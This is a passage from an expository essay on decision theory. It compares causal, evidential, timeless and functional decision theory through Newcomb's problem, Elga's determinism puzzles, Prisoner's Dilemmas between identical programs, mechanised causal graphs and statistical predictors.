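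5. Steps 2 to 4 imply that P_raise(D) is at most P_down(not D), which contradicts step 1.

Suppose she holds the probability of D fixed at 95%. Then H has a probability of at least 95% if she raises her hand and at most 5% if she doesn't, so in the second problem raising it is worth at least $950,000 and keeping it down is worth at most $51,000. Suppose instead that she holds the probability of H fixed at 50%. Then D has a probability of at most 50% whether or not she raises her hand, so raising it cannot be the better option in the first problem. As Elga concludes, a causal decision theorist must therefore answer no to one of his questions or give up suppositional theories. The proof is not a problem for evidentialists, because they already answer no to the second question.

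### Fusco's reply

Fusco argues that the agent may have different probabilities in the two problems by the time she acts. As in Skyrms's models of deliberation, the prizes on offer influence what she expects to do, and so what she thinks anyone predicted or the laws determined she would do.

In one of Fusco's examples, you are in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. You are initially 75% confident that she expected you to stay. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75, so on Skyrms's model you become steadily more confident that you will stay. In another problem, a second predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and you get $5 if you go to Secaucus. Going is worth $5 more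 whatever she expected, so you become confident that you will go. You start both problems with the same probabilities but end with different ones. Fusco's view is more permissive than Skyrms's. In the first problem, she would also allow going to Secaucus, because that choice is ratifiable too.

The example shows how an agent's beliefs can diverge, but it does not reproduce Elga's conflict, because your original 75% already favours staying in the first problem and going in the second. The reply also has a gap where it returns to the laws, because Elga's steps hold for any probabilities, including those the agent reaches by deliberating. Suppose deliberation about the first problem leaves her certain of H and 95% confident of D. Raising her hand then wins with probability 0.95. If her choice does not affect H, then H is also certain supposing she keeps her hand down. D would then have to be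 false, so keeping her hand down would be a sure win.

To get both answers that Elga's causalist wants, the agent must hold D fixed in the first problem and H fixed in the second. Changing her confidence does not achieve this. Fusco leaves open whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted differently, so Fusco's reply still needs an account of what to hold fixed.

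Fusco also considers the objection that the agent might face both problems at once. Adding the prizes together produces a new problem, in which keeping the hand down no longer dominates if the first problem's prize is worth more than $1,000. A causal decision theorist then has no prior commitment about what to do. This seems right, but it does not help an agent who faces the problems separately.

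### Counterfactuals without miracles

Gallow's 2023 account of counterfactuals would give the agent a reason to hold different facts fixed in different problems. He wants to keep two intuitions about a deterministic world: if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Schwarz explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* how causal models can preserve both.

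On Gallow's account, a statement about what would have happened is true if some correct causal model yields it after an intervention. One such model has a variable for your choice and another for whether the laws are violated, with no arrow between them, so setting your choice leaves the laws intact. Another has variables for your choice and the initial conditions, also with no arrow between them, so setting your choice doesn't change the initial conditions.

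No correct model contains all three variables, because Gallow requires every combination of values of a model's variables to be possible, and only one choice is possible given unbroken laws and the actual initial conditions. On his account, you can therefore say that the laws would have been the same and, separately, that the initial conditions would have been the same, but you can't conclude that both would have been the same. An agent who follows this approach could use a model containing D for Elga's first problem and one containing H for his second, and answer yes to both questions. The proof would not apply to her because she would have no single set of probabilities for D and H together.

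One of the most serious of Schwarz's eleven objections is about combining bets. In a simplified version, one deal pays you $1 if no law is violated, and another pays $1 if the initial conditions are as you think. You are confident of both facts, and on Gallow's account you should accept each deal. A third deal pays the total of the other two. Its payoff depends on both facts at once, so no correct model covers it and the account doesn't determine whether you should accept it, even though accepting it has the same result as accepting the first two.

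Gallow answers that it can be reasonable to bet on each of two propositions but not on their conjunction. For example, you might pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a coin doesn't land heads, or for one that pays $1 if it doesn't land tails, but not for a bet that pays only if it lands neither heads nor tails. This is true, but Schwarz's third deal also pays out when only one of the two facts holds. That makes it a package of two bets rather than a bet on a conjunction, so Gallow's reply doesn't seem to apply to it.

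Schwarz also doubts that your choice and the laws are independent in the way the first model requires. On Lewis's account, a different choice would have needed a miracle, which suggests an arrow from the choice to the laws. To avoid this arrow, Gallow counts some worlds with a miracle among the closest to ours even when your choice stays the same. Schwarz sees no other reason to do this. Gallow replies that if only the actual world were closest to itself, a variable that took a certain value only in our world would count as an effect of everything. Schwarz thinks excluding such artificial variables would be better.

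Schwarz also worries that if two correct but partial models of the world's causes can't be parts of a larger one, it isn't clear what they are models of. Gallow suggests that the set of all correct models might represent the world's causal structure, and leaves models with overlapping variables to later research. Schwarz doubts that such models would help Gallow. In any model with all three variables, setting the choice would have to change the past, violate a law or produce an impossible combination, and Gallow's proposal was meant to avoid all of these.

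### Evidential and causal reasoning in one theory

Kment holds both the past and the laws fixed and changes how the agent considers each option. He calls a fact unaffected if the agent's decision is not among its causes. An agent who is certain of an unaffected fact must remain certain of it when she supposes that she takes any of her options. She must also evaluate each option on the assumption that it is possible, meaning compatible with all the unaffected facts.

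If you are certain of determinism, Bet 1 is possible only if the past and the laws lead you to take it. You therefore evaluate it on the assumption that P is false, which gives −1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth +1. If you are certain that the past leaves both options open, assuming that either is possible gives you no information, and you choose as CDT recommends. An agent who is unsure takes an average of the two calculations:

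Value of a = P(predetermined | a is possible) × evidential value of a, given that the choice is predetermined + P(not predetermined | a is possible) × causal value of a, given that it is not

The problem for CDT is larger than the even-handed formula suggests. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, whether or not your choice is predetermined, the forecast is 99% accurate, you give the million a probability of 0.5 beforehand, and you think you are equally likely to take one box or both. If you are certain that your choice is predetermined, you use the evidential figures from the first section, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. If you are certain that it isn't, you use the causal figures, $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If r is your credence that the choice is predetermined, the weight on the evidential figures is r ÷ (2 − r), and one box is better once r is above about 0.2%.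 On these numbers, you should take both boxes only if you are almost sure that your choice is not predetermined.

The theory also treats a choice that is almost predetermined differently from one that is fully predetermined. If the past gives one of your options a 99.99% chance, both options remain possible and the theory recommends taking both boxes. If the past makes that option certain and you know this, it recommends taking only one. Kment replies that the jump follows from a sudden change in what you can learn about the forecast. While both options remain possible, learning that one of them is possible gives you no evidence about the forecast. If the past settles your choice, only the option you will take is possible, so learning that it is possible does give you evidence. This explains where the jump comes from, but it is hard to see why the last hundredth of a percentage point should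 matter so much to your choice.

Kment's theory does not always agree with Ahmed about the laws either. In one version of the case, there is a 60% chance that L is true and the past leads Alice to deny it, and a 10% chance that L is true and the past leads her to affirm it. In the remaining 30% of cases, L is false and the past leaves both options open, with a one-in-seven chance that she affirms L. She sets aside the first possibility when evaluating affirming, which leaves L with a probability of 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 1/4. She sets aside the second when evaluating denying, which leaves a probability of 30 ÷ (60 + 30) = 1/3 that L is false. On Kment's theory, she should therefore deny L, even though she is 70% confident of it. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But she is right with probability 0.7 conditional on affirming L and only 0.3 conditional on denying it, so an evidentialist has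 the same complaint as before.

James Joyce offers a simpler defence of CDT. He argues that if the past and the laws settle what you do, you are not facing a choice, so you should deliberate as if they did not. On this view, it is no objection to CDT that it recommends Bet 1. Kment's counterexample is a choice between two bets for someone who is very confident of determinism. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the possibility of determinism and take the second bet, because it would then pay $1 and the first would pay nothing. A theory does not seem to describe rational action if it rules out betting on a belief just because of what that belief implies about choice.

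Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose a smaller repair, ignoring any outcome that you are certain an option could produce only by breaking the laws. This rules out winning with Bet 1 and losing with Bet 2. Kment shows that this repair fails if chance can also decide the bet. Suppose a coin that landed yesterday had a 40% chance of heads, and you are again certain of determinism. Raising your arm wins $1 if the coin landed heads or the past led you to keep your arm down. Keeping your arm down wins $1 if the coin landed tails and the past led you to keep it down. Each option could win or lose without breaking a law, so the repair excludes nothing and recommends raising your arm, as CDT does. But people who raise their arms win 40% of the time, compared with 60% for people who keep their arms down.

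### Betting on mathematics

Choosing by intervention can still work when a bet depends on a mathematical fact. Suppose an agent can bet on whether the billionth digit of π is even, but hasn't calculated it. The graph can include the digit as a variable with no arrow from the agent's choice. The agent assigns a probability of about 0.5 to the digit being even and chooses by intervention as usual, because it can take either side of the bet whatever the digit is.

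Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program, and Bob offers it his two bets on an arithmetic statement S, which encodes the claim that this program, given exactly this input, outputs "Bet 2". The program has not worked out whether S is true, and it can't change the truths of arithmetic. If the causal model gives S a fixed probability q, the bets again have expected values of 11q − 1 and 11q − 10, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But provided the program runs correctly, S is false if the program outputs "Bet 1", so it loses 1, and true if the program outputs "Bet 2", so it gains 1.

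The earlier repairs are less helpful here. A causal decision theorist cannot say that S would have been different if the past had been different, because arithmetic is the same whatever happened in the past. On Gallow's account, if we assume the program runs correctly, a model cannot include both S and the choice, since their values cannot vary independently. Kment's rule seems to give the right answer, because Bet 1 is possible for a correctly running program only if S is false. But he represents an agent's uncertainty by probabilities over possible worlds, and S has the same truth value in all of them. When he decides which facts are unaffected, he distinguishes some propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds, and to cover this bet he would have to make similar distinctions in the agent's probabilities.

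An intervention on the program's output describes what would happen if a hardware fault or an engineer replaced the output after the program had run. If the program computed "Bet 2" and an engineer changed this to "Bet 1", S would be true and Bet 1 would pay 10. The causal model evaluates this case correctly, but the program is not deciding what an engineer should do to its output. To represent the program's own decision, the model would need a variable for the result of the computation, which would determine both the bet the program places and the truth of S.

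## What if other things depend on the same decision procedure?

A causal model can need a variable for the result of a computation even when nobody is making a decision. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each will multiply 678 by 987 at five o'clock on Tuesday and display the answer, and they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and are sure they will multiply correctly. You haven't worked out the answer, but a reliable source has told you it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two are equally likely.

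Seeing one display would tell you what the other will show, although neither calculator affects the other. A common cause on an ordinary causal graph, such as the factory that made both calculators, doesn't explain this, because you already know exactly how the calculators work and learning about the factory would tell you nothing more. The causal Markov condition makes the displays independent given the physical state of both machines, so the graph gives the wrong probabilities.

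| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Probability on the physical graph | Probability you should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669,186 | 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669,186 | 669,168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669,168 | 669,186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669,168 | 669,168 | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a bet pays $100 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168. On the physical graph, the bet is worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that you wouldn't pay ten cents for it.

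With the calculators, you are still uncertain after seeing everything there is to see, because you haven't worked out what follows from the facts you know. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would not have this kind of uncertainty. The problem does not arise with dice. Suppose two people in the same two places each roll a die and add the result to a number in a sealed envelope, and both envelopes contain the same number. Their totals are correlated, but once you have seen the dice and the number, you can learn nothing more about one total from the other.

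Yudkowsky adds a variable for the product, 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The arrows from the calculators to their displays remain, so the model still allows for a fault in one of the machines. He assigns probabilities to the product's possible values, though some statisticians would object that it has only one value and therefore no probability. He replies that a die in a sealed envelope has also already landed, and that anyone who has to bet on the product needs a number to calculate with. The new variable represents a pattern in your uncertainty, which behaves as if the displays had a common cause. Yudkowsky does not claim that the product exists somewhere and acts on the calculators.

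### Intervening on the output of a computation

If the calculators are running a decision procedure instead of a multiplication, their common output is a choice. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should choose that output for every place the procedure is running. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, which can give different outputs for different inputs, from a computation, which is an algorithm with its input specified. For example, "multiply by 987" is an algorithm, while 678 × 987 is a computation and has only one output.

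1. It draws the ordinary causal graph of its situation, including its own act.
2. It adds a variable C for the output of the computation it is now carrying out.
3. It draws an arrow from C to its act and to everything else that runs the same computation. If something predicts the computation without running it, the agent draws an arrow from C to the prediction and estimates how reliable the prediction is.
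4. It sets C to each option in turn and works out what would follow.
5. It produces the output with the highest expected utility, and so does everything else that is running the computation.

The formula differs from the causal one only in the variable that the agent sets:

Timeless expected utility of a = the sum over o of P(o | do(C=a)) × U(o)

Yudkowsky applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player, Andy, is a mind running on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., has the copy choose, and puts the million in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m., when the contents are already fixed. Arrows run from C to both the copy's choice and Andy's. Setting C to "one box" makes both take one box, and Andy gets $1,000,000, while setting it to "both boxes" leaves the opaque box empty, and he gets $1,000.

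A causal decision theorist can add C to the graph without reaching this answer, by still intervening on Andy's act at eight. The intervention cuts the arrow from C to his act and leaves the copy's choice unchanged, so taking both boxes is again worth $1,000 more. Yudkowsky acknowledges that someone can accept his graphs without accepting his rule for choosing.

Yudkowsky argues for the rule using the example of Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. Whenever Bob sees a player take one box, he correctly infers that the million is inside. But on his own turn, he evaluates his options on a graph where his choice is not connected to the contents. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case. Bob can answer that he believes the same things about himself as about the other players, and that he cuts the arrow to compare his options, not to predict what he will do.

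This answer is consistent, but Bob must be careful about how likely he thinks the million is. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of the last 100 games, so Bob assigns a probability of 0.63 to its being full in his own game. He also has a third option, which is to take both boxes and pay $100 for a bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. Bob values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 and accepts it. The predictor has foreseen that he will take both boxes, so he loses his $100. A causal decision theorist can avoid this mistake by deliberating as Skyrms described, becoming less confident of the million as he becomes surer that he will take both boxes.

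### The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a single game between two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows the other is identical. The table gives one agent's payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
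|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the agent's probability that the other will cooperate. Under CDT, the agent sets its own act and leaves p alone:

Cooperate: 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

Defect: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Under CDT, defecting is worth 1 more, whatever p is. Both agents reason this way, so both defect and get 1. Under EDT, the agent learns from its own act what the other will do. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, provided the agent gives both acts nonzero probability. Under TDT, one variable determines both acts, so the agent compares the same two figures and cooperates.

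The other player does not have to be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein mention an artificial agent that is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers do whatever they expect the agent to do, setting its output gives

Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the programmers are right more than 75% of the time.

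Soares and Fallenstein think CDT goes wrong by treating the action as an isolated variable. An action results from the activity of many transistors or neurons, and it isn't obvious where to draw a boundary around it. For example, if some decisions require more computation than others, an agent might overheat while working one out, and a model that contains only the final action omits this effect. Treating the action as isolated also ignores a logical constraint in the game between identical agents. One agent cannot cooperate while the other defects, but CDT changes one agent's act while holding the other's fixed.

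Soares and Fallenstein accept that CDT gives the right advice to someone who can rewrite one agent's code after the copying but before the game. That person should make the agent defect, because the change will not affect the other copy. They add that someone writing the code before the copying should not make the agent follow CDT. A causal decision theorist can agree, because at that stage the code affects what both agents do. The two sides disagree about the running program. A causal decision theorist thinks that it can affect only one act, like the later programmer, while Soares and Fallenstein think that it chooses for both copies.

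### What functional decision theory changes

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) develop this approach further in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on the calculation. If two calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because buying a green calculator in place of one would not have changed the other's colour.

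Let M be the agent's model of the world, which includes its probabilities and its graph, and let x be what it has observed. The agent intervenes on a variable for the output of its own procedure when given M and x:

FDT value of a = the expected utility given do(FDT(M, x) = a)

The model therefore contains a variable that refers to the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless, because the agent needs only a name for the output and does not have to know its value in advance.

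FDT differs from CDT in how an agent responds to observations as well as in which variable it sets. A CDT agent conditions on what it sees, while an FDT agent uses an observation to determine which output it chooses, but not to rule out other possibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put the million in the second box if she expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full.

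Suppose the agent sees the million. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An FDT agent instead asks what its procedure should return when it sees a full box. If it would take the $1,000 on seeing an empty box, the values are

Take one box when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both boxes when the second is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

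The agent leaves the $1,000 behind. When it evaluates the second policy, it assigns a 99% probability to finding an empty box, even though it is looking at a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this may seem strange, but defend it on the grounds that such agents usually find the million.

### Are causal interventions impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim, as Yudkowsky did in 2010, that causal decision theorists evaluate their options by imagining something impossible. When Andy considers taking both boxes while the copy's choice stays the same, he imagines his act changing without a change in the function that produces it. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Bob can see that the world he imagines is inconsistent, because in it two faithful runs of the same computation give different results.

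A calculator *can* display the wrong number if radiation hits its circuits. An intervention on Andy's act describes a similar fault, as in the last section's bet on arithmetic. Such an intervention is impossible only if we also assume that both machines work perfectly. The better objection, which also applies to that bet, is that a CDT agent calculates the effects of a malfunction instead of the effects of its decision.

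The charge also applies to TDT and FDT. A deterministic computation has only one output, so setting C to anything else describes something impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says that a timeless agent does not yet know which of the worlds it imagines is the possible one, whereas a causal agent can see the contradiction in advance. This distinction is less clear if the agent can predict itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent that is almost certain to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but still evaluates taking both by imagining its function with the other output. On Yudkowsky's view, the distinction holds as long as there is some chance that further thought will change the agent's mind, but an agent that had proved what it would choose would have no such chance.

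Yudkowsky and Soares use the same point to answer the dominance argument for taking both boxes. Taking both is better in every state of the world if the state includes the prediction, but taking one is better if the agent holds fixed the connection between its function and the prediction. They conclude that dominance cannot settle which theory is right, because each has its own rule for what to hold fixed.

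### Where each theory intervenes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to compare the theories on a single graph. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, such as "take one box".

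In a graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to the act and to the mechanism that produces the forecast, and both the act and the forecast affect the payoff. The theories apply different operations to this graph.

| Theory | Operation | Effect on the forecast | Information the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | The act is evidence about the rule, and so about the forecast | Records of what similar agents did and received |
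| CDT | Set the act | None, because the arrow from the rule to the act is gone | Results of an experiment that assigns acts at random |
| FDT | Set the decision rule | The forecast changes with the rule | The effects of changing the rule wherever it operates |

The experiment for CDT works only if the predictor cannot foresee which act the experimenters will assign. If it could, its prediction would still match the act, and the results would not show what happens when only the act changes.

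An experiment could also provide the information that FDT needs in Newcomb's problem. Researchers would randomly assign decision rules, rather than acts, to participants before the predictor examined the participants. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this method for a theory they call updateless CDT, in which an agent sets its decision rule on an ordinary causal graph without conditioning on what it has observed.

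The game between identical programs shows how this theory differs from FDT. On a physical graph, the shared source code is a common cause of the two programs' decision rules, so an intervention on one rule does not change the other. An FDT agent instead imagines that the source code produces a different rule everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical notion of causation, and say that nobody has explained how to discover the effects of such a change by observation or experiment, even in principle.

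| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent and full | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

FDT therefore combines two separate changes to CDT. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind when it can see the million because it ignores the observation, and it cooperates with its copy because it uses a logical notion of causation. MacDermott and colleagues think these cases matter for AI systems in particular, because people can copy a program or inspect its code.

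The post *Decision theory* similarly distinguishes between intervening on the agent's act, its physical circuitry and the output of its algorithm. An agent that sets its own circuitry takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor scanned that circuitry. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same agent cooperates only if its circuitry physically influences the other player. A commenter on the post explains that whichever variable the agent sets, it must treat that variable as uncorrelated with everything the variable does not affect.

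A causal decision theorist can object that the second kind of agent ignores time. The predictor scanned the circuitry yesterday, and the agent chooses today. If the graph has one variable for yesterday's circuitry and another for today's, setting today's does not affect the scan, and the agent takes both boxes. A model with a single variable for the circuitry, or for the decision rule, already assumes that the agent's choice today also sets what its circuitry or rule was yesterday.

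Mechanised graphs also help avoid the kind of loop that made the museum's forecasts contradictory. Suppose the predictor in the transparent version forecasts whether the agent will take one box. An agent that takes one box only when it sees no million will always prove her wrong, because the forecast affects what it sees and therefore what it does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making forecasts depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its act. The predictor then forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a full box, and the graph has no loop.

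### When the timeless and causal answers coincide

If C affects nothing except the agent's act, and the act always matches C, it makes no difference which of them the agent sets. Setting C to a makes the act a, and everything else changes only as a result of the act:

P(o | do(C=a)) = P(o | do(A=a))

Timeless and causal expected utility are then equal for every option, which is why CDT is safe when the third condition holds. The condition still holds if other processes run the same computation, as long as they do not affect anything the agent cares about. For example, an identical program on a distant planet makes no difference if its choices do not affect the agent's payoff.

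Yudkowsky's version of the smoking example shows that the two theories can agree even when an act and an outcome have a common cause. A gene makes people more likely to chew gum and more likely to die of throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. In his graph, the gene determines which of two computations a person runs but does not change the output of either. The probability that the agent has the gene therefore stays the same whether the agent sets its act or its output. Chewing gum lowers the agent's risk of death by 10 percentage points with the gene and 3 without it, so both theories recommend chewing.

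FDT and CDT can agree about which option is best but disagree about how much better it is. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking example, people with the lesion love smoking and run one procedure, while everyone else runs another. The agent cannot tell which procedure it is running. When an agent that loves smoking evaluates its procedure's output, it finds that the output affects its act only if it has the lesion. If the lesion has a probability of 0.2 and the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000, smoking is better by $200 under FDT and by $1,000 under CDT.

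A predictor can have a good record without predicting the agent's computation. A commenter on *Decision theory* imagines a predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on the player's forehead. A red dot indicates a brain disorder that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot indicates a normal brain. People with normal brains have always taken both boxes, so the predictor has never been wrong. But a player with a normal brain cannot change the dot by reasoning differently. No arrow runs from C to the forecast, so TDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. An agent therefore has to know how the predictor works, because a correlation between acts and forecasts is not enough to show that the third condition fails.

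### Which processes run the same computation?

To draw the arrows from C, the agent must decide what else is running its computation. This is easy for exact copies, but few real processes are. Yudkowsky's first extension treats two computations as one if they provably have the same output. When a schoolteacher told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, Gauss got 5,050 without adding them one by one. A predictor might likewise find a quick way to work out what Andy will do, and its computation and Andy's could then share a variable.

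Other predictors may rely on similarity. Suppose Andy is in a room with green walls, and a predictor simulates him a million times in rooms of every colour except green. The simulations have slightly different inputs, so they don't run exactly the same computation as Andy. If 999 in every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the predictor can be confident that the real one will too. In such cases, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and assigns a probability that the prediction is right. He argues for this direction because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not change Andy.

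Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and doubts that causal graphs are suited to uncertainty about mathematics. Knowing the first event in a chain of causes usually leaves some doubt about the last, whereas the first statement in a chain of proofs implies all the others, and any doubt about them comes from not having followed the proofs.

People's reasons are harder still to compare. Mary wonders whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman wonders whether Norman should. These are different questions, but they look the same if each person asks, "Should I chew gum?" Yudkowsky suggests that Mary and Norman are in a sense running the same computation, but he gives no general rule for deciding which differences to ignore.

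In the comments on *Decision theory*, one reader objects that it may be impossible to find out whether two programs always produce the same results from the same inputs. He would rather compare the two physical processes directly, as we can call two plants similar without supposing that both are instances of an ideal plant. Another reader replies that "computation" in Yudkowsky's theory means the process of thought described abstractly, not just its inputs and outputs. The definition matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma because two players who cooperate for quite different reasons could be running the same computation if only inputs and outputs count, but not if the process counts. A third reader would hesitate to cooperate with most people, because those who have studied the dilemma have usually learned to defect, and those who cooperate by instinct are following a sense of honour instead of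 his reasoning.

An agent can act without being certain that the other player is running its computation. Let s be its credence that it is. If it isn't, suppose the other player cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does. With the payoffs used earlier, setting C gives

Cooperate: 2s + (1 − s) × 2q

Defect: s + (1 − s) × (2q + 1)

The first value exceeds the second by 2s − 1, so the agent should cooperate if s is above 0.5, whatever q is. This rule helps when the agent is uncertain about an ordinary fact, such as whether the other player has the same code. It helps less when the agent knows both programs in detail and still can't say whether they count as the same computation, because it is then unclear what s is the probability of.

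### What if the computation had a different output?

Even with exact copies, the agent must work out what would follow if its computation had an output it cannot have. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They want an operation that gives the probability of everything else if a logical statement is true, but they do not know how to define one for false statements. They therefore assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its function's output. They call the question of how to construct this graph "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

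They consider avoiding the problem by asking what would happen if the agent used a different procedure, since a different procedure could have a different output. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined the procedure the agent has. To keep the forecast accurate, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating the old procedure as if it behaved like the new one, which raises the same question.

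Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about statements that may turn out to be impossible. For example, a mathematician can explore what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, meaning that only finitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. If she reaches a contradiction, she has proved the conjecture. But the agent needs an answer that changes some logical facts and leaves the rest alone, so it has to stop before it reaches a contradiction.

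Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Program A multiplies 678 by 987 and cooperates if the product ends in 6, which it does. Otherwise it defects. Program B has different code but calculates the same product and follows the same rule. There are two possible answers to what B would have done if A had defected. In the first, the product would have ended in another digit, so B would have defected too and A would have received 1. In the second, the product would have been the same but A would have responded to it differently, so B would still have cooperated and A would have received 3. Cooperating gives A 2, so defecting is worse on the first answer and better on the second. A physical intervention has a definite result, because a fault that made A defect would not affect B. For an intervention on A's output, someone has to choose between the two answers before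 drawing the graph.

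## Can causal decision theory manage without a timeless adjustment?

The timeless adjustment has agents choose the output of their decision procedure wherever it runs, so they have to ask what would follow if a computation had a different output. Causal decision theorists who keep to ordinary causal graphs avoid that question, but they have to explain why people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem nearly always leave with less money than those who take one. David Lewis put this challenge in the title of a 1981 paper, "Why ain'cha rich?" If causal decision theory (CDT) can meet it, agents may not need the timeless adjustment.

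### Richer people and better boxes

Suppose again that the forecast is right 99% of the time. The table shows what each group would receive on average from the boxes it actually faces.

| | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both |
|---|---|---|
| People who in fact take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| People who in fact take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers compare what the two groups get on average, which is $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers. Two-boxers compare the figures within each row, where taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. They say one-boxers get more because the predictor offered them better boxes. On this view, one-boxers still give up $1,000 they could have taken, while two-boxers get the most they can from a worse offer.

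An evidentialist can answer that the predictor offers the million to anyone who will take one box, whatever their reasons, so two-boxers are responsible for missing it. Two-boxers reply that by the time they choose, they can no longer affect whether the million is in the box. The two sides disagree about whether a choice is right because no remaining option would bring the agent more, or because people who choose this way do best. More evidence about who gets rich would not settle this, because both sides already accept every figure in the table.

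They also agree that an agent should commit to taking one box if it can do so before the predictor examines it, because the commitment then helps cause the forecast. So taking one box can be the best policy to adopt beforehand even if taking both is the best act now. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that how early the agent must commit depends on the predictor. If the predictor used the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment could influence the forecast, and CDT would give the agent no reason to make one. Cooper et al. therefore judge policies by an evidential standard, on which one box is still the better policy. A causal decision theorist need not accept that standard as a test of acts.

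### Predictors that use statistics

In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the statistician Radford Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem once we say how the predictor works. The two theories disagree when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, which requires no special powers. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6, but Neal thinks many would still take one.

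His predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as education or brain volume, and knows how often people in each category take one box. One of his examples has two categories, with these figures for 1,000 people:

| Category | People | Would take one box | Would take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Smaller | 200 | 110 | 90 |

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. The forecast is right for about 116 of the 150 one-boxers and 654 of the 850 two-boxers, or 77% of each group. A participant's expected payoff is $770,000 conditional on taking one box and $231,000 conditional on taking both.

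An example with three categories reaches an accuracy of about 71%. These accuracies are calculated from invented figures. To collect real ones, the predictor would have to convince early participants that it was already accurate, which Neal admits would be expensive and dishonest. The nearest thing to a test is a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The stakes were about a dollar, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule using the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time for each choice. Neal warns that this is probably too high, because they picked the rule to fit the same 40 people.

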